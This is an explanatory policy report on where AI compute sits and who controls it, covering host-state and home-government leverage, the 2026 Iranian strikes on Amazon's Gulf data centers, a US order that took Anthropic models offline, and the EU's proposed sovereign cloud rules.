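Counts of chips avoid the problem with cloud regions, though they show who owns the chips and not who operates them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that the five companies' combined share had risen to 71% from 63% in early 2024. Other American companies also own chips, so the total American share is higher.

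Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute. That excludes smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad, so it understates what Chinese developers can use. China's share is higher when measured by electrical power, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% on that measure. The forecast treats this ownership figure as China's share by location, which is reasonable only if most Chinese-owned chips are in China. That is likely, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The forecast puts Europe's share by location at roughly 5%.

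No public dataset yet gives both the location and the operator of most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has a database that tracks individual sites using satellite images and permits, but its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered only 46% of global AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites it covers are American, so adding them up by country would exaggerate the American share.

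Recent construction raised the share of the world's hyperscale data center capacity located in the United States from 52% to 55% in the three years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025). Synergy's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that five of the 20 largest hyperscale locations were outside the United States by August 2026, down from seven two years earlier, but it also lists Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia among the fastest-growing.

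Governments elsewhere have started more projects without foreign partners. In CNAS's index of 185 government-backed AI projects, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. About half of the 2026 projects that CNAS added had none. A partner in this index may only supply chips, so the figures don't show how many projects have a foreign operator. They may also overstate how independent the projects are, since Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects and a government may not list every vendor.

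The five largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's *Data centers* are all American-owned and in the United States. The database also covers foreign sites, including DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, which draws 473 megawatts, more than a third as much as the largest site in the database. Even for sites it has studied closely, Epoch sometimes cannot tell who uses the chips or how many each customer rents, because cloud companies often keep those contracts secret.

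## What risks come from where the chips are?

A host government can shut down all the chips on its territory at once, even if it doesn't know who rents them. Local police can enter the building that houses them, no matter who runs it. A spy can get a job there, and a hostile neighbor's drones may be able to reach it.

### What a host state can do to a foreign operator

An operator's chances of resisting its host country depend on how much warning it gets and what it wants to save. Files can leave the country quickly, but buildings and racks of chips cannot. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, an operator could copy a model's weights abroad in about 80 seconds if they filled one terabyte. A hospital group's 10-petabyte archive would take more than nine days. With an hour's notice, the operator would save the model and lose the archive, unless it already had a copy elsewhere.

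A host government can cut power to the data centers on its territory, for good reasons or bad ones. The UAE had a good reason on March 1, 2026, when "objects" started a fire at an Amazon site and the authorities cut power to a cluster of the company's data centers, according to Tuoi Tre News. Amazon expected restoration to take at least a day. A power cut may come without notice, but batteries and generators give the operator time to save the progress of a training run and shut the machines down in order. They don't help if officials are already inside the data center.

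Withdrawing a permit is usually slower, because the operator can appeal and use the time to move its customers to other countries. The operator still loses the building and the grid connection. In the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, a typical new project takes 22 to 42 months to go from approval to running chips.

The operator's best defense against seizure of a data center is to delete the encryption keys. An operator that keeps the keys abroad can make every drive in the building unreadable within seconds, but it loses any data stored only there. A raid is more dangerous if the machines are running, because a model in use normally sits unencrypted in the chips' memory. Deleting the keys doesn't protect the chips themselves, which the host country's engineers could reset and use to run other software for years, even without spare parts or updates from the supplier.

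Inspections are harder to refuse, since every government has legitimate reasons to check fire exits and working conditions. A company can escort the inspectors and keep the server cabinets locked, but the inspectors will still learn roughly how many chips there are, how much power they draw and where the cables run, which would help anyone planning a theft or a seizure.

A host government can also pressure local employees. A careful operator gives its technicians physical access to the site but no access to customers' data, and requires a colleague in another country to approve sensitive commands. If the police detain a technician, headquarters can close that person's account in minutes, but it cannot get the technician released or run the site for long without people there to replace broken parts.

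When a host country demands data under its own law, the operator can challenge the demand in court, or hand over encrypted files if only the customer has the keys. If it loses in court, it has to comply, accept the penalty or leave. Some host countries' laws also make leaving harder. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes customers who must keep their data in the country and would risk severe fines if they backed it up in London or Frankfurt.

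Saudi Arabia and the UAE have proposed "digital embassies" to reassure foreign customers. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that foreign governments and companies would keep their data and systems under their own national laws, wherever the servers are. This could settle many ordinary disputes over court orders. But the host could withdraw its promise in a serious quarrel, and the power supply would still be in the host country.

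A threat may be more useful to the host than any of these measures. Closing a site would reduce the host's tax revenue, cut off its own hospitals and banks if they use the service, and frighten other investors, while a threat does the host much less harm. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, so even a short closure would be expensive for the operator. The operator can ignore the threat only if it has spare chips elsewhere, and these are scarce. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with Amazon's cloud business, said people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

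A government that buys its computing from a data center in another country can't inspect the building or stop someone else from closing it. This gives governments a reason to want data centers at home.

### Spies in the building

The intelligence service of the host country or a third country may prefer to leave a data center running and steal from it. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, are most worried about colocation, the renting of space in shared buildings. They estimate that colocation sites make up more than 90% of public data centers worldwide and hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model inches from the servers of a Chinese company that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws.

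In such a building, short-term local contractors often swap servers and make repairs. Someone with regular access could plant a listening device near a rack, or replace a part with one that sends information out. Attackers could also exploit the flaws that researchers regularly find in GPUs, in cooling and management systems, and in virtualization software, which lets several customers share one machine. Some of these flaws let one customer see another's work.

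Shah and Feldman give no example of a tenant who stole a model this way. The lack of an example is weak evidence of safety, because companies rarely have to disclose such break-ins. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to US data centers, notes that American operators aren't required to report physical intrusions and seldom do. A developer with its own building avoids the risk from other tenants, but it still has to trust its technicians and equipment makers.

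Putting the site in the United States doesn't remove these risks. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone who works in an AI data center. According to industry surveys cited by the American Security Project, breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet physical security standards, but most critical infrastructure is privately owned and not covered by those standards. American companies also buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling equipment from China.

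A data center can also be a place to spy from. Shah and Feldman write that in 2024 US officials forced a Chinese-owned site in Wyoming to close because they feared Beijing would use it to watch a nearby nuclear missile base. Washington could close the site because it was on American soil. If it had been beside an American base in another country, Washington would have had to ask the host government to act.

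Shah and Feldman think that tampering is much easier overseas, away from American oversight. This is surely true in some countries, but oversight in the United States is weak too. They report that a proposal to make cloud companies verify their customers and a rule on how data centers should store model weights have both been effectively abandoned, and that the Trump administration shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment in early 2026. A Finnish site with vetted staff could well be safer than an American site with unvetted staff. The clearest disadvantage of a foreign site is that the host country's intelligence service may have the legal power to place people inside or demand help from those who work there.

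### Depending on a host

Even a friendly country with honest technicians can gain leverage over the countries whose chips it hosts. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to rely on foreign sites, the host countries could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and the cost of moving would make it hard to undo. Brookings compares this to Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated, but calls the comparison imperfect and doubts that data centers will ever be so concentrated. Still, if training clusters that are slow to replace were concentrated in a few foreign places, Washington might end up committed to defending them.

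If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, the whole world would run short of new chips, whereas a closed data center takes only its own chips out of use. A company can also build a replacement data center in two or three years, and many countries could host it. But in that time, a developer whose largest training cluster was in the closed data center could fall behind by a generation of models or more. The danger therefore depends more on whether any one developer has its largest cluster abroad than on how much compute is abroad in total.

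CSIS argues that compute, unlike oil, has no single source that a country can capture, because it requires chips, software, energy and buildings, often from different countries. The country hosting a data center can withhold the building and energy but usually not the chips. It has the stronger position in a short crisis because it can shut down the computing immediately. In a long dispute, the country supplying the chips has the stronger position, since it can stop further shipments and wait for the old chips to become outdated.

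The CSIS analysis, published shortly before the war with Iran, argued that AI would tie Washington to the Gulf just when the official US security strategy was treating the region as less important. It cited two earlier attacks. In 2019, drones hit two Saudi oil plants and disrupted nearly half of the country's production. In 2024, four cables in the Red Sea were cut, disrupting about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the drone strikes but denied cutting the cables.

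It isn't clear how far the United States would be obliged to defend Gulf data centers if it came to depend on them. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines Washington's duty to protect privately owned data centers abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts them.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the attacks damaged three Amazon data centers on March 1. Drones struck two in the UAE directly, and a drone that came down nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain.

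Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, according to The Stack. It described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, and the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

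The damage went beyond what Amazon had planned for. AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers in the same area. Customers can spread their work across zones so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't stop the service. This works well for accidents because they rarely affect two zones on the same day, but an enemy with many drones can attack several at once. The first strikes put two of the three zones in the UAE out of action.

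The disruption in Bahrain got worse in April, when the war hit a second zone there and took the whole region offline. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take months, Tom's Hardware reported. It had suspended some billing and urged customers to move everything they could reach. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that on September 15 AWS wrote off as unrecoverable any data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. AWS promised Bahrain's customers another update in early 2027, by which time the region will have been fully offline for about nine months.

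Most customers had moved before the losses became permanent, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon could offer them space in other countries, which is an advantage of a large foreign operator. This was less useful to customers legally required to keep their only copy at home. Such rules were meant to protect data from foreign governments, but in the Gulf they may have exposed some of it to Iranian drones.

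Attacks and threats continued after a truce in the spring. When the fighting resumed in July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation at the time, and Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. European satellite images do show damage at two sites in the Bahraini towns of Zallaq and Askar, according to ICT Business.

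### Did Iran aim at the place or the company?

Iran has mostly explained the strikes by pointing to whom Amazon served. The Guards said in July that the company "plays a major role in completing information" for the American army. NDTV reports that Tehran considers any facility in the Middle East that the US military uses for strikes on Iran a legitimate target. Brookings says Iran's stated reason for the March attack was the Bahrain site's support for American military and intelligence operations. But the American Security Project says the purpose was to find out whether the sites gave such support, which would mean that Iran attacked on a suspicion.

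Such statements need some caution, because a government that has knocked out a bank's app has good reason to describe the target as military. It also isn't publicly known what, if anything, the US military was running in those buildings. It could have used Amazon's cloud from data centers thousands of miles away, in which case the strikes would have hurt Gulf banks more than American commanders.

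bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reports that on March 31 the Guards named 18 companies as future targets and accused American technology firms of helping to track people for assassination. Sixteen were American and two were based in the UAE, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies*. The list included Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, Boeing and JP Morgan. Amazon was not on it, yet its Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, so the list was a better guide to whom Iran blamed than to where the next drone would land.

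Chips are at greater risk where an enemy can reach them. Amazon has far more servers in the United States than in Bahrain, but Iran hit the ones in Bahrain, which were within its reach. Iran was also firing at Gulf states that host American bases, whether or not those states had data centers. Location within a country matters too. Stargate UAE, a large AI data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate site.

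At the damaged site in Askar, Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company, runs the building and Amazon has its equipment inside. The damage suggests that a Gulf state can't make a data center safe by having a national company run the building while an American company runs the servers. Replacing Amazon altogether might lower the risk, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, since two Emirati companies are also on the Guards' list.

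Iran could attack only buildings within range, and the link to America probably influenced which of them it chose. How much is hard to tell without a full record of what Iran hit and missed, including other companies' data centers. Moving a data center out of range removes the drone threat whoever runs it, while changing the operator reduces that threat by an unknown amount.

A Gulf government may weigh this risk differently because it cannot relocate. The American Security Project warns that if American-linked data centers become regular targets, some host countries may turn to Chinese companies. Those countries would get less advanced chips but might face fewer drone attacks.

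### What the war did to investment

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also used their model of a 100-megawatt data center to estimate the cost of the war, comparing their peacetime result with two scenarios.

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance premium, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
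| Value in the UAE compared with the United States | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long war, the UAE loses 11.3 percentage points against the United States. A year's delay lowers the value of an American site by about 5.5%. If it lowers the value of an Emirati site by about as much, delay explains roughly half of the UAE's loss, and insurance and building costs explain the rest. These estimates are highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects is hard to find.

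The insurance figures may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In the long war scenario, the owner spends 1% of the site's capital cost on premiums, which would insure only a fifth of that cost if the $5 million is a yearly price. The price may have fallen since, but insurers had also cut the amount they would cover, and many ordinary commercial policies exclude war.

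Large data centers are hard to insure even in peacetime. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. An owner in the Gulf may therefore have to bear much of the risk itself, which is easier for a sovereign wealth fund than for a company that needs bank loans.

So far the largest projects have stayed in the region. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were keeping their big data center plans in September, according to Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos* (2026), and Amazon says it is replacing what it lost in the UAE. The main change is to the layout of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six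 unnamed sources, says the campus will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The 1-gigawatt first phase is expected to continue where it is, with extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details for security and resilience.

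Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and northeast. Brookings doubts that these measures can reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones or protect the power lines outside. Spreading the chips out would help more with serving customers than with training. Small sites can each answer users' questions, but a large training run works best with its chips close together because they must constantly exchange data.

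American companies also have reasons to keep looking for data center sites abroad. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. The American Security Project reports that an estimated 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

### How much could the United States lose?

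One reply to these worries is that the Gulf has too little compute for its loss to matter much to the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. By December 2025, a single Texas site, Stargate Abilene, was already running at least as much capacity as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would add. Amazon's results also support this reply. Its cloud business took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Haranas reports, even though its Bahrain region was offline for most of the quarter.

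This argument is good for the present but weaker for what is planned. At its full 5 gigawatts, the Emirati project would be half the size of the 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems that OpenAI has announced it will deploy. A developer that put its largest training cluster there could suffer badly even if the country's total share stayed small.

The host country also has no reason to be reassured by this argument. Amazon could lose its whole Bahrain region and still report record sales, but a Bahraini company whose only copy of its data was there would lose it permanently.

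## What power does running a data center give the operator's home government?

The operator's home government can get what it wants from a data center by sending an order to the company's headquarters, while the host government has to send someone to the building. If the company obeys, an engineer on another continent can copy a customer's files or close its account, and the host may find out only afterwards or never. The US government has the most to gain from this, since Richardson and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the world's compute is either in the United States or run by American operators.

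### Territory and nationality

Under international law, a state may regulate what happens inside its borders, including in data centers run by foreign companies. It may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad, but its power to enforce those rules there is more limited. FBI agents can't search a data center in Dublin without Irish consent, so the US government has to put pressure on people and property at home, for example by asking a judge to fine the company.

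Microsoft challenged the reach of this power after American prosecutors obtained a warrant in 2013 for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. The company refused to hand them over, arguing that US warrants don't apply abroad. The government answered that Microsoft staff in the United States could retrieve the emails, so no search would take place in Ireland. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress ended the case by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled.

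The CLOUD Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need the kind of order that US law already required, generally a judge's warrant for the contents of messages. The act covers any provider that American courts have jurisdiction over, whatever its nationality, which may include a French cloud company with enough business in America. Even an American company might have nothing to hand over if only a foreign partner can retrieve the data.

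A company that objects to a US order for customer data can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. The CLOUD Act gives the company 14 days to do so, but only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first countries with such agreements in force. For customers from other countries, the company has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which the judge weighs the foreign state's interests against American ones. France has no agreement, so whether a French hospital's records are disclosed could depend on how much weight an American judge gives to French law.

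The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations. For intelligence, American agencies have relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them make American companies help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. No judge approves the individual targets, and a company that objects must go to a court that mostly sits in secret. In 2024 Congress extended the law to more companies with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications, which may include data center landlords.

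China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend to servers that a Chinese company's subsidiary runs in, say, Riyadh. Huawei has maintained that Chinese law doesn't oblige it to plant back doors abroad, and the intelligence law does limit the duty to assistance "in accordance with law". But the parent company and many of its engineers are in China, and if they hold the passwords, the government could probably get access through them even if the law doesn't reach the subsidiary.

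The bigger difference between the two countries is how a company can challenge an order. Microsoft kept the Dublin emails from prosecutors for more than four years while it argued in open court. A Chinese company that thinks an intelligence agency has overstepped may complain to a higher authority, but there is no well-known case of a Chinese cloud provider fighting such a request in court. American orders can still harm foreigners, but a government choosing between the two operators has some reason to think the American one can delay an order.

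### What the operator can carry out

A home government's order to an operator can achieve only what the operator is technically able to do. Administrator credentials give the operator the most power. An engineer who has them can copy a customer's disks or take a snapshot of a running machine, and the technicians on site will see nothing unusual. Some operators require a colleague in the host country to approve such commands, but this protects the customer only if headquarters can't change the rule by itself.

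Encryption can limit the home government's power to read data, depending on who holds the keys. If the operator holds them, it can decrypt whatever a court demands. If the customer chooses the keys but stores them in the operator's key service, the customer still has to trust the operator's software. If the customer keeps the keys on its own equipment, the operator can hand over only encrypted files. Even this protects stored data better than data in use. Confidential computing narrows the gap by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the chip. This shifts much of the trust from the cloud company to the chip designer, which for AI is usually American too.

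Software updates are another source of power. A company that writes and signs a system's updates can change how the system behaves, including how it handles encryption keys. It can also stop sending them. A national cloud that lost its American updates might run for months, but it would become dangerous to use much sooner, because attackers quickly exploit unpatched flaws. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Google Cloud finding that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, down from 32.

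Suspending an account is the simplest measure. It requires no decryption and no one on site, and holding all the encryption keys gives a customer no protection against it.

Heim and colleagues describe four ways a government could use compute providers to regulate AI. They compare the providers' role to that of an airline, which must keep a security plan, record its passengers, check their identities and refuse boarding to some of them.

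A provider acts as a *securer* when it protects model weights and other customer data from thieves. A home government could set one security standard for every site its companies run, at home or abroad. As a *record keeper*, the provider records who used how much compute. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from reporting. In many cases, they write, the provider would hold the records and release them only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation, though regulators might want advance notice of very large training runs. As a *verifier*, the provider checks facts such as whether a customer is who it claims to be or whether a developer has a license for its model. As an *enforcer*, it limits or ends a customer's access.

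The proposals are meant to prevent harm from the most advanced AI, and they would leave most customers alone. But a government could use the same abilities to gain leverage, because an operator that can switch off an unlicensed model can also switch off a licensed one. Heim and colleagues recognize part of the difficulty. They warn that developers may move to countries with less oversight, and that American providers could find it harder to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments.

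### Who decided to cut customers off?

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, even though the data was in the EU. heise online's *Not sovereign* explains that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools and town halls.

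Carniaux added that Microsoft challenges requests it considers abusive. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that he said no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing figures on government requests in 2013. This is the company's own account, and US secrecy orders can limit what it discloses. His testimony shows that Microsoft would have to obey a valid order, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the US government sends one.

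A month later Microsoft did cut off a customer in India, but to enforce European rather than American sanctions. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, and within days Nayara's staff had lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after stopping it. The EU could put pressure on Microsoft because the company does a great deal of business in Europe.

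In September 2025 Microsoft investigated the military of a close American ally and enforced its own rules against it, without an order from any government. The Guardian and its partners had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files, found support for parts of the story, and disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data elsewhere before the cutoff, so enforcement is less effective when the customer expects it.

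The clearest case of a government order involved a model developer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order didn't cover, according to the Irish law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

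The U.S. government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline to Comply* (2026) reports that the company publicly disagreed with the government but took the models offline. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

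The location of the chips made no difference throughout those 18 days. But the order went to Anthropic, which rents much of its compute from cloud companies, so it targeted the data centers' customer rather than their operator. A German company serving Fable 5 from a German building would still have lost access to the model, even though it kept its chips. Replacing an American operator protects a country from orders to that operator, but not from orders to companies further up the supply chain, such as the model's developer.

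### Sovereign cloud rules

Host countries can respond by buying only from cloud providers that a foreign government would struggle to command. China already does something similar, with Chinese companies operating the mainland versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds under license. The EU has proposed graded restrictions of this kind for its public sector.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) responds to Europe's growing dependence on foreign cloud providers. Three companies from outside the EU have more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries that foreign laws could compel access to data and that a foreign decision could interrupt service. The Act would require public bodies to buy cloud services at one of four "assurance levels", and governments would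 assess which activities need more than the lowest. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the strictest level, and William Fry gives the Commission's working assumptions about demand.

| Level | Who may control the provider | Location and staff | Other main conditions | Expected share of public-sector workloads |
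|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone whose home law doesn't require early reports of software flaws | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Self-assessment | About 70% |
| 2 | Anyone, with safeguards against foreign access, cutoffs and sanctions | Staff also in the EU | Independent audit, full list of software components | About 20% |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission approves | Staff must be EU citizens | As level 2, with stricter rules on technical support | The remainder, roughly 9% |
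| 4 | EU owners only | As level 3 | "High" security certificate, effective control of all software | About 1% |

Level 1 is mostly about where the servers are, but its condition on software flaws depends on the nationality of the company that controls the cloud. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours. A cloud controlled by a Chinese company would therefore probably fail Level 1, the lowest level, even if all its servers were in Frankfurt.

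Level 2 would require the American companies to prevent access by a foreign state, which Carniaux has testified Microsoft can't guarantee. Customer-held keys might be enough to protect stored files. Preventing a cutoff is harder, because the European subsidiary would need its own credentials, staff and working copy of the software, and would have to keep operating after its parent received an order to stop. William Fry expects that a US provider may have to ring-fence its European business to a significant degree.

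At level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country only if its government has no power to make providers disrupt a service, enforce sanctions that EU law doesn't recognize, or hold back state-of-the-art technology. Washington's order to Anthropic, issued nine days after the Commission published the proposal, is an example of what would disqualify a country. American companies could still take part through partners. For example, S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales, offers Google's cloud technology under its own control. Washington can't order Google to open accounts that Google can't access, but it could still order Google to stop supplying updates.

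The criteria apply to software but not hardware, so a provider could fill a level 4 data center with Nvidia's chips. But level 4 requires that no foreign company control the development of any software component, and Nvidia controls much of the software that AI developers use to run its chips. Read literally, the rule would forbid that software, leaving the chips of little use at least until European alternatives exist.

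All of this is still a proposal, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on November 18, 2026. The Parliament and the member states' governments both have to approve the law, and William Fry thinks adoption before 2027 is unlikely. Governments would then have a year to finish their first risk assessments and up to another year to move any service that needs a higher level, so a ministry using an American cloud might not have to leave it before 2029. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow.

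### Are such rules worth their cost?

In *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a CSIS paper, Whyman objects that sovereign clouds give more control but no more technical security. They also cost more and slow innovation, and Whyman thinks they have a poor record and often end as stranded investments. Microsoft's first German cloud fits this description. A Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to customers' data, and Microsoft's engineers needed its permission to reach the data. This arrangement was a credible defense against American court orders, but customers paid extra for fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

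Brackett argues that policy debates often focus on keeping the cloud provider away from customers' information, when keeping attackers out is more urgent. In one experiment the brief cites, attackers used Amazon cloud keys within two minutes of their exposure on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Brackett would start with security measures that customers can verify rather than location requirements.

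This conflicts with the EU's criteria. From level 2 upward, a provider must block remote features in foreign software that could disrupt the system, including during updates, and arrange source code audits of foreign components that matter for security. These checks could catch a hidden off switch, but they could also delay an urgent repair, and five days leaves little time for an audit.

Both objections are strongest when the aim is to protect data from thieves. They are weaker on assured access, which was the problem in June 2026, because even an excellent security team can't help a customer whose provider has orders to disconnect it. Whyman concedes that sovereign clouds offer greater control, which is what a government that fears a cutoff is paying for. That control is a form of insurance, so its price matters, as does how much of the public sector needs it.

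Critics disagree about whether the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act goes too far or changes too little. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, calls the act discriminatory and warns that it could severely fragment the market. Peters writes for CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the act to preserve the status quo because most public bodies could go on buying as they do now. The expected workloads support Irion's view, since about nine-tenths would stay at levels whose requirements American companies can in principle meet. The companies' complaint is stronger for the remaining tenth, where ownership would exclude them however good their security was.

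ICLE, an American research center for law and economics, would keep the strict levels but replace the tests of ownership and citizenship with safeguards such as customer-held keys and security clearance for staff. Those safeguards would address most of what the Senate asked Carniaux about, but they wouldn't help a customer in Nayara's position. ICLE's better argument is that Europe can't realistically insulate itself from foreign chips and frontier models. Even a country that spent heavily on its own cloud could lose access to the model it most wanted to run there.

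### When the host and the home government disagree

A company that gets conflicting orders from two governments usually tries to delay by going to court or asking the governments to settle the matter through official channels for sharing evidence. If it can't delay, it must decide which government's penalties it can bear. EU law restricts the handover of data to foreign authorities, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police without official permission. An American company that obeyed a US warrant for files in Shanghai could put its Chinese staff in danger.

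A government that is neither the host nor the operator's home state can also order the operator to hand over data. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data on servers that the French company OVHcloud ran in France, Britain and Australia. The French authorities warned OVHcloud that handing the data over directly would break French law. An Ontario judge nevertheless upheld the order in September 2025, relying on the company's business in Canada. The order covered even the servers in France, which was both the host country and OVHcloud's home state.

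Local employees often bear the consequences. In March 2016 Brazilian police detained Facebook's vice president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it couldn't read the messages. A judge released him the next day, but no court in California could have prevented his detention.

The company's own interests also limit what its home government can achieve. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and that it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland. It wanted to protect its European sales, so in a dispute it would fight Washington on its customers' behalf. That offers limited reassurance to a hospital, since Anthropic also objected to its order and its customers still waited 18 days. But each cutoff gives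 other customers a reason to leave, and Washington can't use a company to cut off a ministry that has already switched to another provider.

Suppose the US government ordered an American operator to disconnect a Gulf ministry, and the host government ordered the operator's local staff to keep it connected. Headquarters could cancel the staff's credentials, and the ministry would lose its service. If the host government then seized the building and the chips, the company would lose its data center, but the ministry still wouldn't get back its accounts or any data whose encryption keys were in America.

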